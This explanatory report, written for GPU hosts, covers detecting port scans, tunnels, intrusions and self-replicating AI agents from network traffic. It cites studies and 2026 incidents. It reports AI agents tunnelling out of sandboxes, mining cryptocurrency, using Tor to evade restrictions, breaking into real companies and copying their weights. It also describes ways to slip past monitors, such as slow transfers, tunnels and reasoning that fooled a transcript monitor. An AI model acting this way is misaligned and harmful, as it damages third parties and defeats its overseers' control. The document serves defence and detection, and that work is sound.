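Paying for computing is also much easier than earning the money for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) calls an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least covers the cost of model use, outside tools, rented computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. If those costs were $12, $2, $10, $0.50 and $3 a day, the agent would need to earn at least $27.50 a day. The Funding Agent doesn't show that an agent can fund itself, because its wallet holds contributions from users. A host who found an agent's address could compare the money coming in with the rental price, but might not know whether that money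 came from customers or from the agent's owner.

Some projects claim much more. Sigil, who created an open-source project called the automaton, describes it as an agent that needs no human operator and stops existing if it can't pay. On the same page, Sigil announces the purchase of more servers for Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents rent GPU time through decentralised networks, which would make them tenants like any other, but it presents a design and doesn't report an agent doing this.

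*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) disputes that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. Agents can already use ordinary financial services through software, and whoever runs the server can still shut them down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* similarly notes that an agent that supports itself but is tied to a single machine stops when the machine does, however much money it has. Many supposed agents also appear to do very little. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (2026) surveyed more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects with an AI label and examined ten investment agents closely. Most did not carry out trades on their own. Developers said that even on platforms with over 17,000 agent launches, the vast majority were "basic API integrations".

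The x402 payments are the closest thing to a count of agents spending money, but they are a poor measure. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, found 136.7 million of them on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. About 85% of the payments either demonstrably went in a circle or stayed within a group of linked addresses. Because the facilitator pays the fees, anyone can generate millions of payments almost for free. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue, though more of the money may have gone to real sellers whom the researchers couldn't identify.

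Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, tried to estimate the agents' share across three blockchains. After removing payments that didn't look like commerce, Hodge was left with $25.62 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% (about $150,000 to $1.9 million) appeared to come from agents. Because a scheduled script and an agent leave identical payment records, Hodge had to assume that an agent pays varying amounts while a script keeps paying the same price. The estimate would therefore miss an agent that buys one thing repeatedly. The ledger doesn't mark which payments used x402 either. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), they look like any other USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature.

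A host might still trace an x402 payment to its payer with a simpler method than TRAP. Sellers in the public catalogue list the address where they receive payment. If the host sees a container contact a listed seller, it can look up who paid that address in the next few seconds. Ling and colleagues matched the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base to only 811 receiving addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than four dollars in total. When a seller has so few customers, a single payment could be enough to identify the container's wallet. For a busy seller, the host would have to compare several payments, as in TRAP. Neither Ling and colleagues nor Hodge tested this method, and it would fail if the tenant paid through an intermediary that uses one wallet for many customers.

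## Recognising scans, tunnels and intrusion attempts

A port scan is far easier for a host to spot than wallet or model traffic, because most of it happens before any encryption starts. Wallet and model traffic looks much like other web traffic, so the host has to pick it out by its sizes and timing.

To open a TCP connection, software in the container first sends a short packet requesting one. The other machine accepts if a program is listening on that port, and usually refuses if none is. If the address is unused or a firewall drops the packet, no answer comes back. TLS and SSH begin encrypting only after the other machine has accepted, so the host can see how every attempt ended.

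Suppose tenant B's container tries port 22 on 1,000 random addresses and 30 of them accept. The host records 1,000 new destinations within a minute or so, 970 failed connections and about 60 kilobytes of outgoing probes. An ordinary training job might contact 40 destinations in a day, nearly all of which accept, and download 20 gigabytes. The host can recognise the scan from the number of destinations and the share of failures, though it hardly shows in the byte totals.

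### A test that counts failures

A host could set a limit on new destinations, but ordinary browsing could exceed it. In 2004 the intrusion detector Snort flagged any address that contacted five others within 60 seconds, and a container could do that by opening one web page with content from several servers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) introduced a test that relies on failed connections instead.

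A study of one day's connections from outside computers to each of two research laboratories found that, apart from known attackers, most of these computers either succeeded in nearly all their connection attempts or failed in nearly all of them. A scanner fails often because it doesn't know which addresses have servers.

The test compares two explanations for a source's behaviour. If the source is ordinary, each attempt to reach a new address succeeds with probability 0.8. If it is scanning, the probability is 0.2. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the results so far if the source is scanning, divided by their probability if it is ordinary. It starts at 1, and each result changes it by a fixed factor:

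- A failure multiplies it by (1 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.8) = 4.
- A success multiplies it by 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4.

The person running the test chooses how often it may be wrong. Jung and colleagues allowed a false-alarm probability of 0.01 and asked for a detection probability of 0.99. The test declares a scan when the ratio reaches 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 and clears the source when the ratio falls to 0.01 / 0.99 = 1/99. Between these thresholds, more evidence is needed.

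Applied to B's container, the test might run like this:

| New destination | Result | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No answer | 4 |
| 2 | Refused | 16 |
| 3 | Accepted | 4 |
| 4 | No answer | 16 |
| 5 | No answer | 64 |
| 6 | No answer | 256 |

The ratio passes 99 at the sixth destination. Without the success, it would have passed 99 at the fourth, because three straight failures give 4³ = 64 and four give 4⁴ = 256. In general, the ratio passes 99 when failures outnumber successes by four. Only the first attempt to each address counts, so a program that retries one dead server 500 times adds a single failure.

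The paper's formula predicts that a scanner will contact 5.4 addresses on average before the test catches it. The formula ignores that the ratio changes by a factor of four at each step, and counting whole steps gives about 6.6. In the laboratories' records, the test usually caught real scanners sooner, after four or five addresses, because most of them failed to connect much more than 80% of the time.

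In the larger laboratory's records, excluding known worms and traffic to blocked ports, the test found 96.0% of the scanners, and 96.3% of its alarms were correct. Snort found 12.6% of them, and 61.5% of its alarms were correct. These figures somewhat overstate the test's accuracy. Nobody knew for certain which outsiders were scanning, so Jung and colleagues labelled most of them by their share of failed connections, which is also what the test measures, and they describe their argument as nearly circular.

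### Turning the test around

The laboratories were looking for outsiders scanning their networks, while a host wants to know whether a container is scanning outsiders. The arithmetic is the same, but the original test stops monitoring a source once it has classified it as benign, so it would miss a container that trains a model for six days and starts scanning on the seventh.

*Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Jung, Schechter and Berger, 2004) adapts the test to machines on one's own network that become infected by a worm, a program that scans for new machines to infect. A host can get most of the benefit by also never letting the ratio fall below 1, which prevents past successes from hiding a later scan.

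The price of watching continuously is a steady supply of false alarms. How many depends on how often ordinary connections fail, and the following figures are calculated from the rule above:

| Share of attempts that fail | Needs 4 net failures | Needs 6 net failures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (scanner) | Alarm after about 6 new destinations | After about 9 |
| 20% (ordinary) | False alarm every 560 | Every 9,090 |
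| 5% (ordinary) | False alarm every 150,000 | Far rarer still |

A host would benefit from measuring the failure rate of a few routine rentals before choosing a threshold. Waiting for six net failures seems worthwhile, since it lets the scanner reach only three more machines.

The success rate of a scan also depends on its targets. Random internet addresses mostly don't answer, but most servers on a list of known web servers will accept the connection, so the test will miss a program that works through such a list. Even if only 40% of a scanner's attempts succeeded, the paper's formula would raise the average number of addresses needed to detect it from 5.4 to 11.8. For this kind of scan, the rate of new destinations is a better clue. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) presents a sequential test based on that rate. This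 test would probably also flag a tenant who is downloading training data from thousands of websites.

The test can detect slow scans because it has no time limit. A container that tried one random address an hour and did nothing else would trigger an alarm within a working day. The test missed five of 32 worm-infected machines at one laboratory and six of 51 at the other, because they had contacted too few addresses in the day for it to reach a decision.

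A slow scan is harder to detect in a busy container. If B's software probes one unused address an hour but also reaches three new websites, the successful connections offset the failed ones. Running a separate test for each port solves much of this problem, because a scan for SSH servers then shows up on port 22, whatever the training job is doing on port 443. Jung and colleagues also propose taking the service into account, partly because successful connections to other services can otherwise hide a scan.

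### Programs that fail for ordinary reasons

Peer-to-peer software is the most likely source of false alarms on a rented machine. A Bitcoin node starts with a list of other nodes, many of which will have gone offline or changed address. If 60% of its connection attempts fail, the test raises an alarm after only about 12 new peers. Alsaleh and van Oorschot point out in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services come and go on many networks, which causes more failures unrelated to scanning.

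The host can usually tell failed connections to dead peers from a scan by looking at the attempts that succeeded. A node keeps its successful connections open for hours and exchanges a lot of data over them, while a scanner tends to close them at once or try a login. The destination ports help too, since a Bitcoin node's peers mostly listen on port 8333.

At the larger laboratory, the test wrongly flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless outsiders. Web crawlers and proxies accounted for 29 of these. Three were servers answering connections the laboratory itself had opened, and one was a mail sender that was probably using an old address list. Crawlers matter to GPU hosts because people use them to collect training data. Most dead links won't count against a crawler, though, because the connection succeeds if the page is missing but its server is still running, and the crawler has no address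 to try if the server's name no longer exists.

None of these explanations fits probes of the host's own network well. Docker's default settings let a container contact other machines on the local network, so B's software could try 192.168.1.1, 192.168.1.2 and so on until it reached the host's router, printer or family laptop. A job running on a stranger's machine has very little reason to do this, although some cluster software does search for neighbouring machines. A firewall rule can block connections to private addresses and log the attempts.

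### Break-ins are harder to see than scans

The complaint about tenant B's machine involved thousands of failed SSH logins at one server. The sequential test would have missed them because the server accepted each connection before rejecting the password. Since all the attempts went to the same address, the test would have counted them as one success.

Flow records would still show the attack. Password guessing produces thousands of short, successive connections of nearly equal size to the same port. A deployment script can also make many short SSH connections, but it normally connects to a few of the tenant's own machines, and its logins succeed, so it goes on to transfer files or run commands.

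Attacks on websites are much harder to see because TLS encrypts them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real companies' systems. One model read login details from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, which makes a website run the attacker's database commands. In encrypted traffic, both would have looked like web requests. But the same model had first scanned roughly 9,000 targets, which would have produced about half a megabyte of traffic if it sent each one a single probe.

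An intruder with a stolen password is even harder to notice, because the host sees the same traffic as when a legitimate user logs in. The host therefore has a decent chance of detecting software that scans for targets, but a poor chance of detecting the break-in itself.

### What a tunnel hides

A *tunnel* carries one program's traffic inside another connection. When someone scans through a tunnel, the host sees traffic to only one address, so the sequential test cannot count the scan's connection attempts.

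In a *reverse SSH tunnel*, the container opens an SSH connection to an outside server and sets that server to listen on a port, say 9000. When someone connects to port 9000, the server passes the data back through the existing SSH connection, and the SSH program in the container delivers it to a local service. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't stop this, because the only connection passing through it is outgoing.

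A *VPN* (virtual private network) wraps whole packets and sends them to a server that forwards them under its own address. Docker containers normally lack the permissions to set one up in the usual way, though some VPN software works without them. *Tor* passes traffic through several relays run by volunteers, so that no single relay receives both the user's address and the destination's.

*DNS tunnelling* hides data in lookups. The container looks up a name such as mzxw6ytboi.t.example.com, whose first part is an encoded message. The resolver forwards the lookup to the server responsible for t.example.com, and whoever runs that server decodes the message and puts a reply in the answer. A name can have at most 253 characters, which leaves room for about 140 bytes of data in a common encoding. Sending one megabyte takes about 7,000 lookups, so this method suits short messages better than model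 files.

| Tunnel | What the host sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse SSH | A long outgoing connection, SSH's unencrypted version line, bursts that begin with incoming data | Whether it is a tunnel or an ordinary session, who is using it, which service they reach |
| VPN | One busy connection, while other destinations and lookups largely disappear | Every destination beyond the VPN server |
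| Tor | A connection to a relay, usually one on Tor's public list | The site, and the other relays |
| DNS tunnel | Thousands of long, never-repeated names under one domain | The message, if its sender encrypted it |

The last row assumes that the host runs the resolver or that the lookups are unencrypted. With encrypted DNS, the host sees only an unusual amount of traffic to a resolver. Long one-off names can also come from harmless software, such as mail filters that check senders against a blocklist, so the host should look up who runs the domain.

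How much the host can see depends on the direction of the tunnel. If the tenant sends web traffic into the container over SSH and it leaves for the internet from there, the host sees every destination in the flow records as usual. If the container sends its traffic out through a VPN, the host sees none of them. But the victim of a scan sent through the VPN would see the VPN server's address, so the complaint would go to the VPN company rather than the host.

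A tenant who wants to avoid these checks can disguise or spread out the traffic, so clean records don't prove that nothing happened.

Automatic classifiers can confuse one kind of encrypted traffic with another, as the Bitcoin detector did with a disguised Tor connection. Known addresses are a more reliable way to identify traffic. An alert about Tor exposed a misbehaving agent in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor on the morning of July 28. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and had used Tor to get around network restrictions on GitHub. They stopped all the runs within an hour of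 the alert.

Traffic monitoring can't be expected to work much better than this, but it still missed the start of the unsanctioned behaviour on July 25. The Tor alert also didn't show that an agent was responsible, but AISI's staff already knew that agents were running on the system and could read the agents' records.

### Tunnels that tenants need

On a rented GPU, an SSH connection is no more suspicious than a web request. Most tenants reach their containers over SSH, and many forward a port through the session to open a notebook or training dashboard in their own browser. *Crossing the Streams*, a 2026 paper on SSH security, lists instructions for SSH tunnels from the manuals of PostgreSQL and MySQL, two of the most widely used databases.

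Large research clusters depend on SSH even more. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that national laboratories and classified sites often expose only SSH to the outside. The system it describes also uses SSH to carry an agent's calls from the user's computer to a model on the cluster's GPUs, so the agent can treat the model as local.

Even outgoing tunnels have everyday uses. Gradio, a popular tool for building web pages around AI models, can create a public link to a demo by opening a connection from the container to an outside server, which relays visitors' traffic back through it. A student who shares an image generator this way has set up much the same thing as a reverse SSH tunnel. A tenant may also need a tunnel because their office firewall blocks the usual ports.

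A tunnel alone is therefore a poor reason to accuse anyone. It is more suspicious if it appears alongside a scan, or if the address at its other end is on abuse lists in connection with attacks.

### The ROME case

ROME is the best-documented example of an agent scanning, tunnelling and mining together. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) were training it when its mining set off firewall alerts at Alibaba, and they describe the incident in *Let It Flow*.

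ROME was being trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Its tasks involved running code and using tools inside sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to limit its network access. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

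The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, suspecting misconfigured rules for outgoing traffic or an intruder. But the violations recurred across different training runs, with no obvious pattern in their timing.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their system records and the logs of the training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent had called tools and run code. They read the model's logs for those episodes and found that the agent itself had started the steps that caused the traffic. In the most striking case, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address. It had also diverted GPUs from training to mining.

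The agent wasn't instructed to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it. *Let It Flow* calls the behaviour an instrumental side effect of reinforcement learning, meaning that the agent did these things as a means to something else. The paper doesn't report how many episodes were involved, how much the agent mined or who controlled the outside address, so it's hard to judge what the tunnel was for. The evidence that the agent opened the tunnel is much stronger, because the logs matched the firewall's records.

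### The same alerts without the logs

If B's container had produced this traffic on a rented machine, the GPU would be busy and the host's records would show attempts to reach addresses on the local network, a long connection to what might be a mining pool, and an SSH connection to an unfamiliar server.

Mining would be the obvious explanation for B's traffic, and a host might look no further. The probes of the local network would suggest that an intruder had probably taken over the container. Intruders who find a badly protected server often install mining software, look for other machines nearby and set up a way to get back in. A notebook server that B had left open without a password would be enough to explain all three kinds of traffic. The host might also suspect that B was a criminal, or a security researcher who was careless about getting permission.

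An agent acting against its owner's wishes would be far down that list. The Alibaba team also first suspected a bad configuration or an intruder, even though they knew that agents were running on those servers. A host doesn't know whether a tenant is running agents, and it doesn't have the episode times or the model's logs.

Logs of tool calls would not always reveal a tunnel either. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers a check that compares the destinations in an agent's tool records with a list of permitted ones. This check could have caught ROME's tunnel if the agent had used a tool that records where it connects, but would have missed it if the agent had opened the tunnel inside a general shell command. A firewall records the connection in both cases, so firewall logs and tool records work best together.

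### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

In 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Many of these cases involved Irregular, a firm that builds such tests. In its exercises, a model's task was to break into a fictional company, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected to the internet.

Anthropic found its cases by reading transcripts. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and by July 24 had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published. Nobody appears to have acted on the scan of 9,000 targets while it was happening. PyPI's automatic checks removed a malicious package about an hour after one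 model uploaded it, but the removal didn't lead anyone to the model.

Reviews of transcripts can miss incidents. In September Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for public internet addresses and other signs of access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. That search found no others as serious. Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A connection log avoids this problem because it records the upload regardless of the model's reasoning.

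Google and Meta learned of their cases from the tester, Irregular. Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public repositories. Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026) reports that Irregular told Google in late July, after the Hugging Face case became public, and that Google confirmed the breaches only when The Wall Street Journal asked in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Google as saying that the model stopped in all three cases.

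Meta's model, Muse Spark 1.1, exploited a weakness in an outside service. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Irregular informed Meta too. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, adds a report that the model changed something in the victim's internal system. None of these accounts describes a traffic alarm that led to the discovery.

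OpenAI got a traffic alarm, but it didn't help much. On June 27, a monitoring tool reported port scanning inside the research network. OpenAI says staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, but the people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Between July 11 and 13, agents from such tests broke into parts of Hugging Face. Another alert, about unusual requests to an identity service, led OpenAI to investigate on July 19. It linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies found the same stolen credentials in their records.

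Unlike the other victims, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It was using a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before anyone had linked the attack to OpenAI, attributed it to an autonomous agent system. The company had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events, including commands and the attackers' code, but still couldn't tell which model was responsible. A host that could see only encrypted traffic would have had much less evidence.

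### Acting on what the traffic shows

A host doesn't need to know who or what is responsible for a scan or an attack before dealing with it. Thousands of login attempts affect the target server in the same way whether B wrote a script, an intruder took over B's container or an agent decided to guess passwords.

A host has strong grounds to contact the marketplace immediately if a container is guessing passwords on other people's machines or scanning the host's own network. After an alarm about failed connections, it is worth checking the ports and the successful connections first, because the container may only be running a peer-to-peer node. A tunnel or a connection to a mining pool is grounds for a report only if a rule prohibits it or there is other evidence of harm.

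The report to the marketplace should identify the rental and give the times with their time zone, the destinations and ports, and the number of attempts and failures. It shouldn't say that an AI agent was responsible unless the host has evidence of that beyond the traffic. The marketplace can ask the tenant, who may have written permission for the scan or may not know that anything is wrong. If the attack continues and the tenant doesn't reply, the marketplace has good reason to stop the container before finding out what was running in it.

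## Recognising a copy being made on another machine

A program that has broken into a second machine, or rented one, can use it to run a copy of itself. Ordinary malware may be only a few hundred kilobytes, so a host would hardly notice the transfer. An agent that also copies its language model has to send far more data. If tenant B's container sent even a modest model to another machine, the host's flow records would show tens of gigabytes of outbound traffic.

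### What a copy needs

A working copy needs weights, a harness, credentials and a machine to run on. The sizes below are rough and exclude the software that serves the model, which adds a few gigabytes.

| Needed | Rough size | Possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| *Weights*, the numbers a model learned in training | 4 GB to over 1 TB | The first machine, a storage service, or a public site such as Hugging Face |
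| Harness, with the prompt and any notes the agent keeps | Kilobytes to a few hundred megabytes | The first machine, or a package index such as npm |
| Credentials, such as passwords and API keys | A few kilobytes | The first machine, or whatever the agent finds on the new one |
| A new machine | Nothing to send | A rental, perhaps paid for from the agent's wallet, or a break-in, often after a scan |

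Only the model weights are large enough to stand out in a host's byte totals, and an agent that calls a remote model can be copied without them.

Researchers first measured these abilities one at a time. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights, setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 when given the hardest version of each. The models could rent cloud machines and write self-spreading programs, but they struggled with identity checks and with setups that had to last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models was a credible threat yet.

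That conclusion is now out of date. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests were simplified versions of the real tasks, and models were still better at getting money and computing power than at setting up a copy and keeping access to it. By May 2026, models could complete the whole sequence in a laboratory.

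### Palisade's study

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a security research group, ran more than 1,000 trials for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Most used two containers on one GPU server. An agent in the first container received a prompt to break into the second and set up a working copy of a model there, and it got no help after that. A trial succeeded if the new model answered a request.

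The targets were deliberately vulnerable. Each ran a website with one fairly simple weakness that exposed login details, and none had the defences a company would normally use. The prompt also named the target. The study therefore tested whether agents could replicate when told to, not whether they would try unprompted or could find suitable machines on the internet.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had no access to their own weights, so they copied the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B instead. The Qwen models copied their own weights.

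| Model running the agent | Trials without a refusal | Weights reached the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 29 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 27 | 16 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first hop | 47 | 9 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second hop | 114 | 22 | 10 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third hop | 94 | 16 | 6 (6%) |

The percentages exclude refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 trials. Progress was still very fast. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, scored only 6%.

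In 17 of the 29 GPT-5.4 trials where the weights arrived, the copy never worked. So a host could record a complete model transfer even though no second agent was running at the other end.

In a separate test, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and the copies continued to Finland and then India without further human input, though the researchers had chosen each target in advance. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes. Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally weak targets, where Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade presents that figure as an upper limit. Real targets with suitable GPUs are scarce and usually better defended.

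There is less evidence that agents would do this on their own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests by late 2025. Air and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that someone planned to replace them.

### How long the weights take to send

The minimum transfer time is the size of the weights in bits divided by the speed of the line. Palisade's larger Qwen model was about 119 GB, or 952 gigabits, which takes 952 seconds at 1 Gbit/s. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. People often reduce the parameters to 4 bits each, which lowers quality somewhat but shrinks the model to about 13.5 GB.

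| Weights | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes | 13 hours 13 minutes |
| 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes |

These times assume that nothing else is using the line. The sender's upload speed matters as much as the receiver's download speed, and many home connections upload much more slowly than they download. Palisade's chain probably needed fast lines, because if Qwen3.6-27B was sent in 16-bit form, the transfer alone would have taken 72 minutes at 100 Mbit/s, longer than an average hop.

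An agent could also send the weights slowly. Spread over a week, 119 GB comes to about 200 kilobytes a second, less than 2% of the 12.5 megabytes a second in the earlier storage estimate. An alarm triggered by sudden bursts would miss this, but a host that adds up the bytes sent to each destination every day would still find 17 GB a day going to one address.

### The objection that 100 gigabytes is conspicuous

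Some security experts doubt that an agent could move this much data unnoticed. In comments to The Guardian, quoted in Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared sending 100 GB through a company's network for every newly hacked machine to "walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also expected such transfers to cause a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network.

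This is a good argument about offices, but it assumes that somebody monitors the network and that 100 GB is far more than the machine normally sends. A small host on a GPU marketplace may keep no records at all, and many tenants transfer large files as part of their work. Air and colleagues list large file transfers among the signs of a replicating agent, but they also point out that moving models is routine in machine-learning infrastructure.

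Training jobs can upload more than a replicating agent would. A *checkpoint* is a copy of a partly trained model that lets the job resume after a crash. A full checkpoint contains the optimiser's working values as well as the weights. With Adam, a very common optimiser, this often comes to about 12 bytes per parameter, or 84 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. A tenant who saves one to outside storage every six hours uploads 336 GB a day, nearly three times the size of Palisade's larger model.

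O'Reilly's objection is stronger if the host compares the upload with the same container's past behaviour. A container that has spent a month answering requests with a language model will have sent mostly short replies. A 54 GB upload from it would be unusual, even if the training job on the next GPU uploads more than that every day.

### Telling a backup from a copy

Comparing uploads with downloads is a reasonable first step. A job that only runs a model downloads the weights once and doesn't need to send them anywhere. Many tenants who customise a model train only a small add-on, often well under 1 GB, and leave the original weights unchanged. If B's container downloads 54 GB from Hugging Face and later uploads 54 GB, neither kind of job explains the upload.

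Full retraining changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so the new model is as large as the old one. This is why the host couldn't tell what B's container had uploaded to Amazon S3. Public sites list the sizes of model files, so the host could check whether an upload matches a particular model. A match would be evidence that the data is a model of that type, but it wouldn't show whether the tenant had retrained it.

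The destination may be more informative. Amazon S3 and Hugging Face are normal places to keep a trained model, but a single address that the container has never contacted before is less usual, particularly if the transfer goes over SSH. In Palisade's trials, the agents used the file-transfer tools rsync and scp, or sent a tar archive through SSH. All three methods normally send the data inside an SSH connection, so a host would have trouble telling them apart. It would see one long connection with nearly all the bytes going out.

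| Evidence | Regular checkpoint backup | Copy sent to a new machine |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The same storage service each time | An address new to this container |
| Timing | Repeats at steady intervals | Once per new machine |
| Size | Much the same each time | Close to the size of the model the container is running |
| Beforehand | Hours of GPU work | Possibly a scan or failed logins |
| Afterwards | Training resumes | Short exchanges with the same address, to install software and test the model |

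A tenant can easily produce the pattern in the right-hand column without an agent. Someone who finds a cheaper GPU may copy a model and its code straight to the new rental, install the software and send a test question. A deployment script that adds a second server for a busy chatbot does the same. Checkpoint backups can also look like replication if the script sends them over SSH to the tenant's own server. The first backup would go to an unfamiliar address, and the host would have to wait for the second to see that it was part of a routine.

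The comparison can also miss a real copy. An agent could upload its weights to an S3 bucket at the same hour every day, and a new machine could download them from there. The first host would see what looks like a model backup to a well-known storage company.

The least ambiguous sequence would be a scan, then a successful SSH connection to one of the scanned addresses, then a model-sized upload to that address. A backup script would not need to scan for its destination. The sequence would be strong evidence of an intrusion, but a person could have carried out the intrusion with the same tools.

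### Copies that the first host hardly sees

All of these comparisons require the weights to pass through the first host's network, which may not happen. In a minority of Palisade's successful trials, the new machine downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead. The agent chose this without being prompted, having worked out that the model was publicly available there. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

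If B's container made a copy this way, the host would see an SSH connection carrying commands, a prompt and perhaps the harness. That might come to a few megabytes. The 119 GB would appear only on the second machine's line, as a download from Hugging Face. An agent whose model weights were unpublished would have to send them itself or upload them somewhere first.

An agent can be copied to another machine without moving the model's weights if the copy uses the model where it already runs. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an AI-driven worm and released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On machines with a suitable GPU, the worm set up its own language model. On machines without one, it installed only the agent, which sent its prompts to a model on one of the GPU machines. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread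 to an average of 20.4 machines. The researchers had planted weaknesses in every target and installed no active defences.

A host whose GPU served such a worm would see model requests arriving from a growing number of addresses, but a chatbot gaining users would produce the same pattern. The worm left more specific traces because Guan and colleagues did not try to hide it. It connected back to its other copies on unusual ports, added its own SSH keys to the machines it entered, and tried the same passwords on one machine after another. Flow records would show the unusual ports and perhaps the password attempts, but not the keys, which would pass inside encrypted sessions.

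In an Anthropic experiment, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stayed on a separate server while it installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a network of eight emulated Android devices, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials, through a port that the researchers had left open. GLM-5.2 is over 1 TB and would take more than two hours to send at 1 Gbit/s. A 4-bit version of the Llama model is about 4 GB and would take around half a minute.

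*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), Anthropic's own account of the work, also describes a worm that either carries its weights with it or downloads them again from a public site. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026 if progress continues at its past rate. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. The experiment didn't show a small model copying itself from start to finish. According to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), it also didn't show replication through commercial data centres. The experiment is still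 a useful example for a host because the model directing the operation never crossed the network to the new machines.

An agent that uses a commercial model API needs to move even less data. The essay *Personality self-replicators* treats the copying of an agent's personality as a separate concern from the copying of a model's weights. A copy of the personality might consist of a harness, some text files with instructions and memories, and an API key. A 5-megabyte copy would take less than half a second to send at 100 Mbit/s, and the host would be unlikely to notice it. The copy would still depend on the API provider, which can see how the key is used and can cancel it.

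The same essay mentions Moltbunker, a project advertised as letting agents deploy and copy containers across a decentralised network. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working equivalent could appear within about a year. On such a network, the agent could ask for a new container through a few small requests, and the first host might never see a connection to the new machine.

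### What the receiving host sees

If the copy rents its new machine, the receiving host sees a new tenant. The tenant logs in over SSH, the container receives a model from Hugging Face or another server and packages from PyPI and npm, and the GPU starts working. B's rental began in much the same way at 14:00. This traffic doesn't show whether a person, a script or an agent rented the machine.

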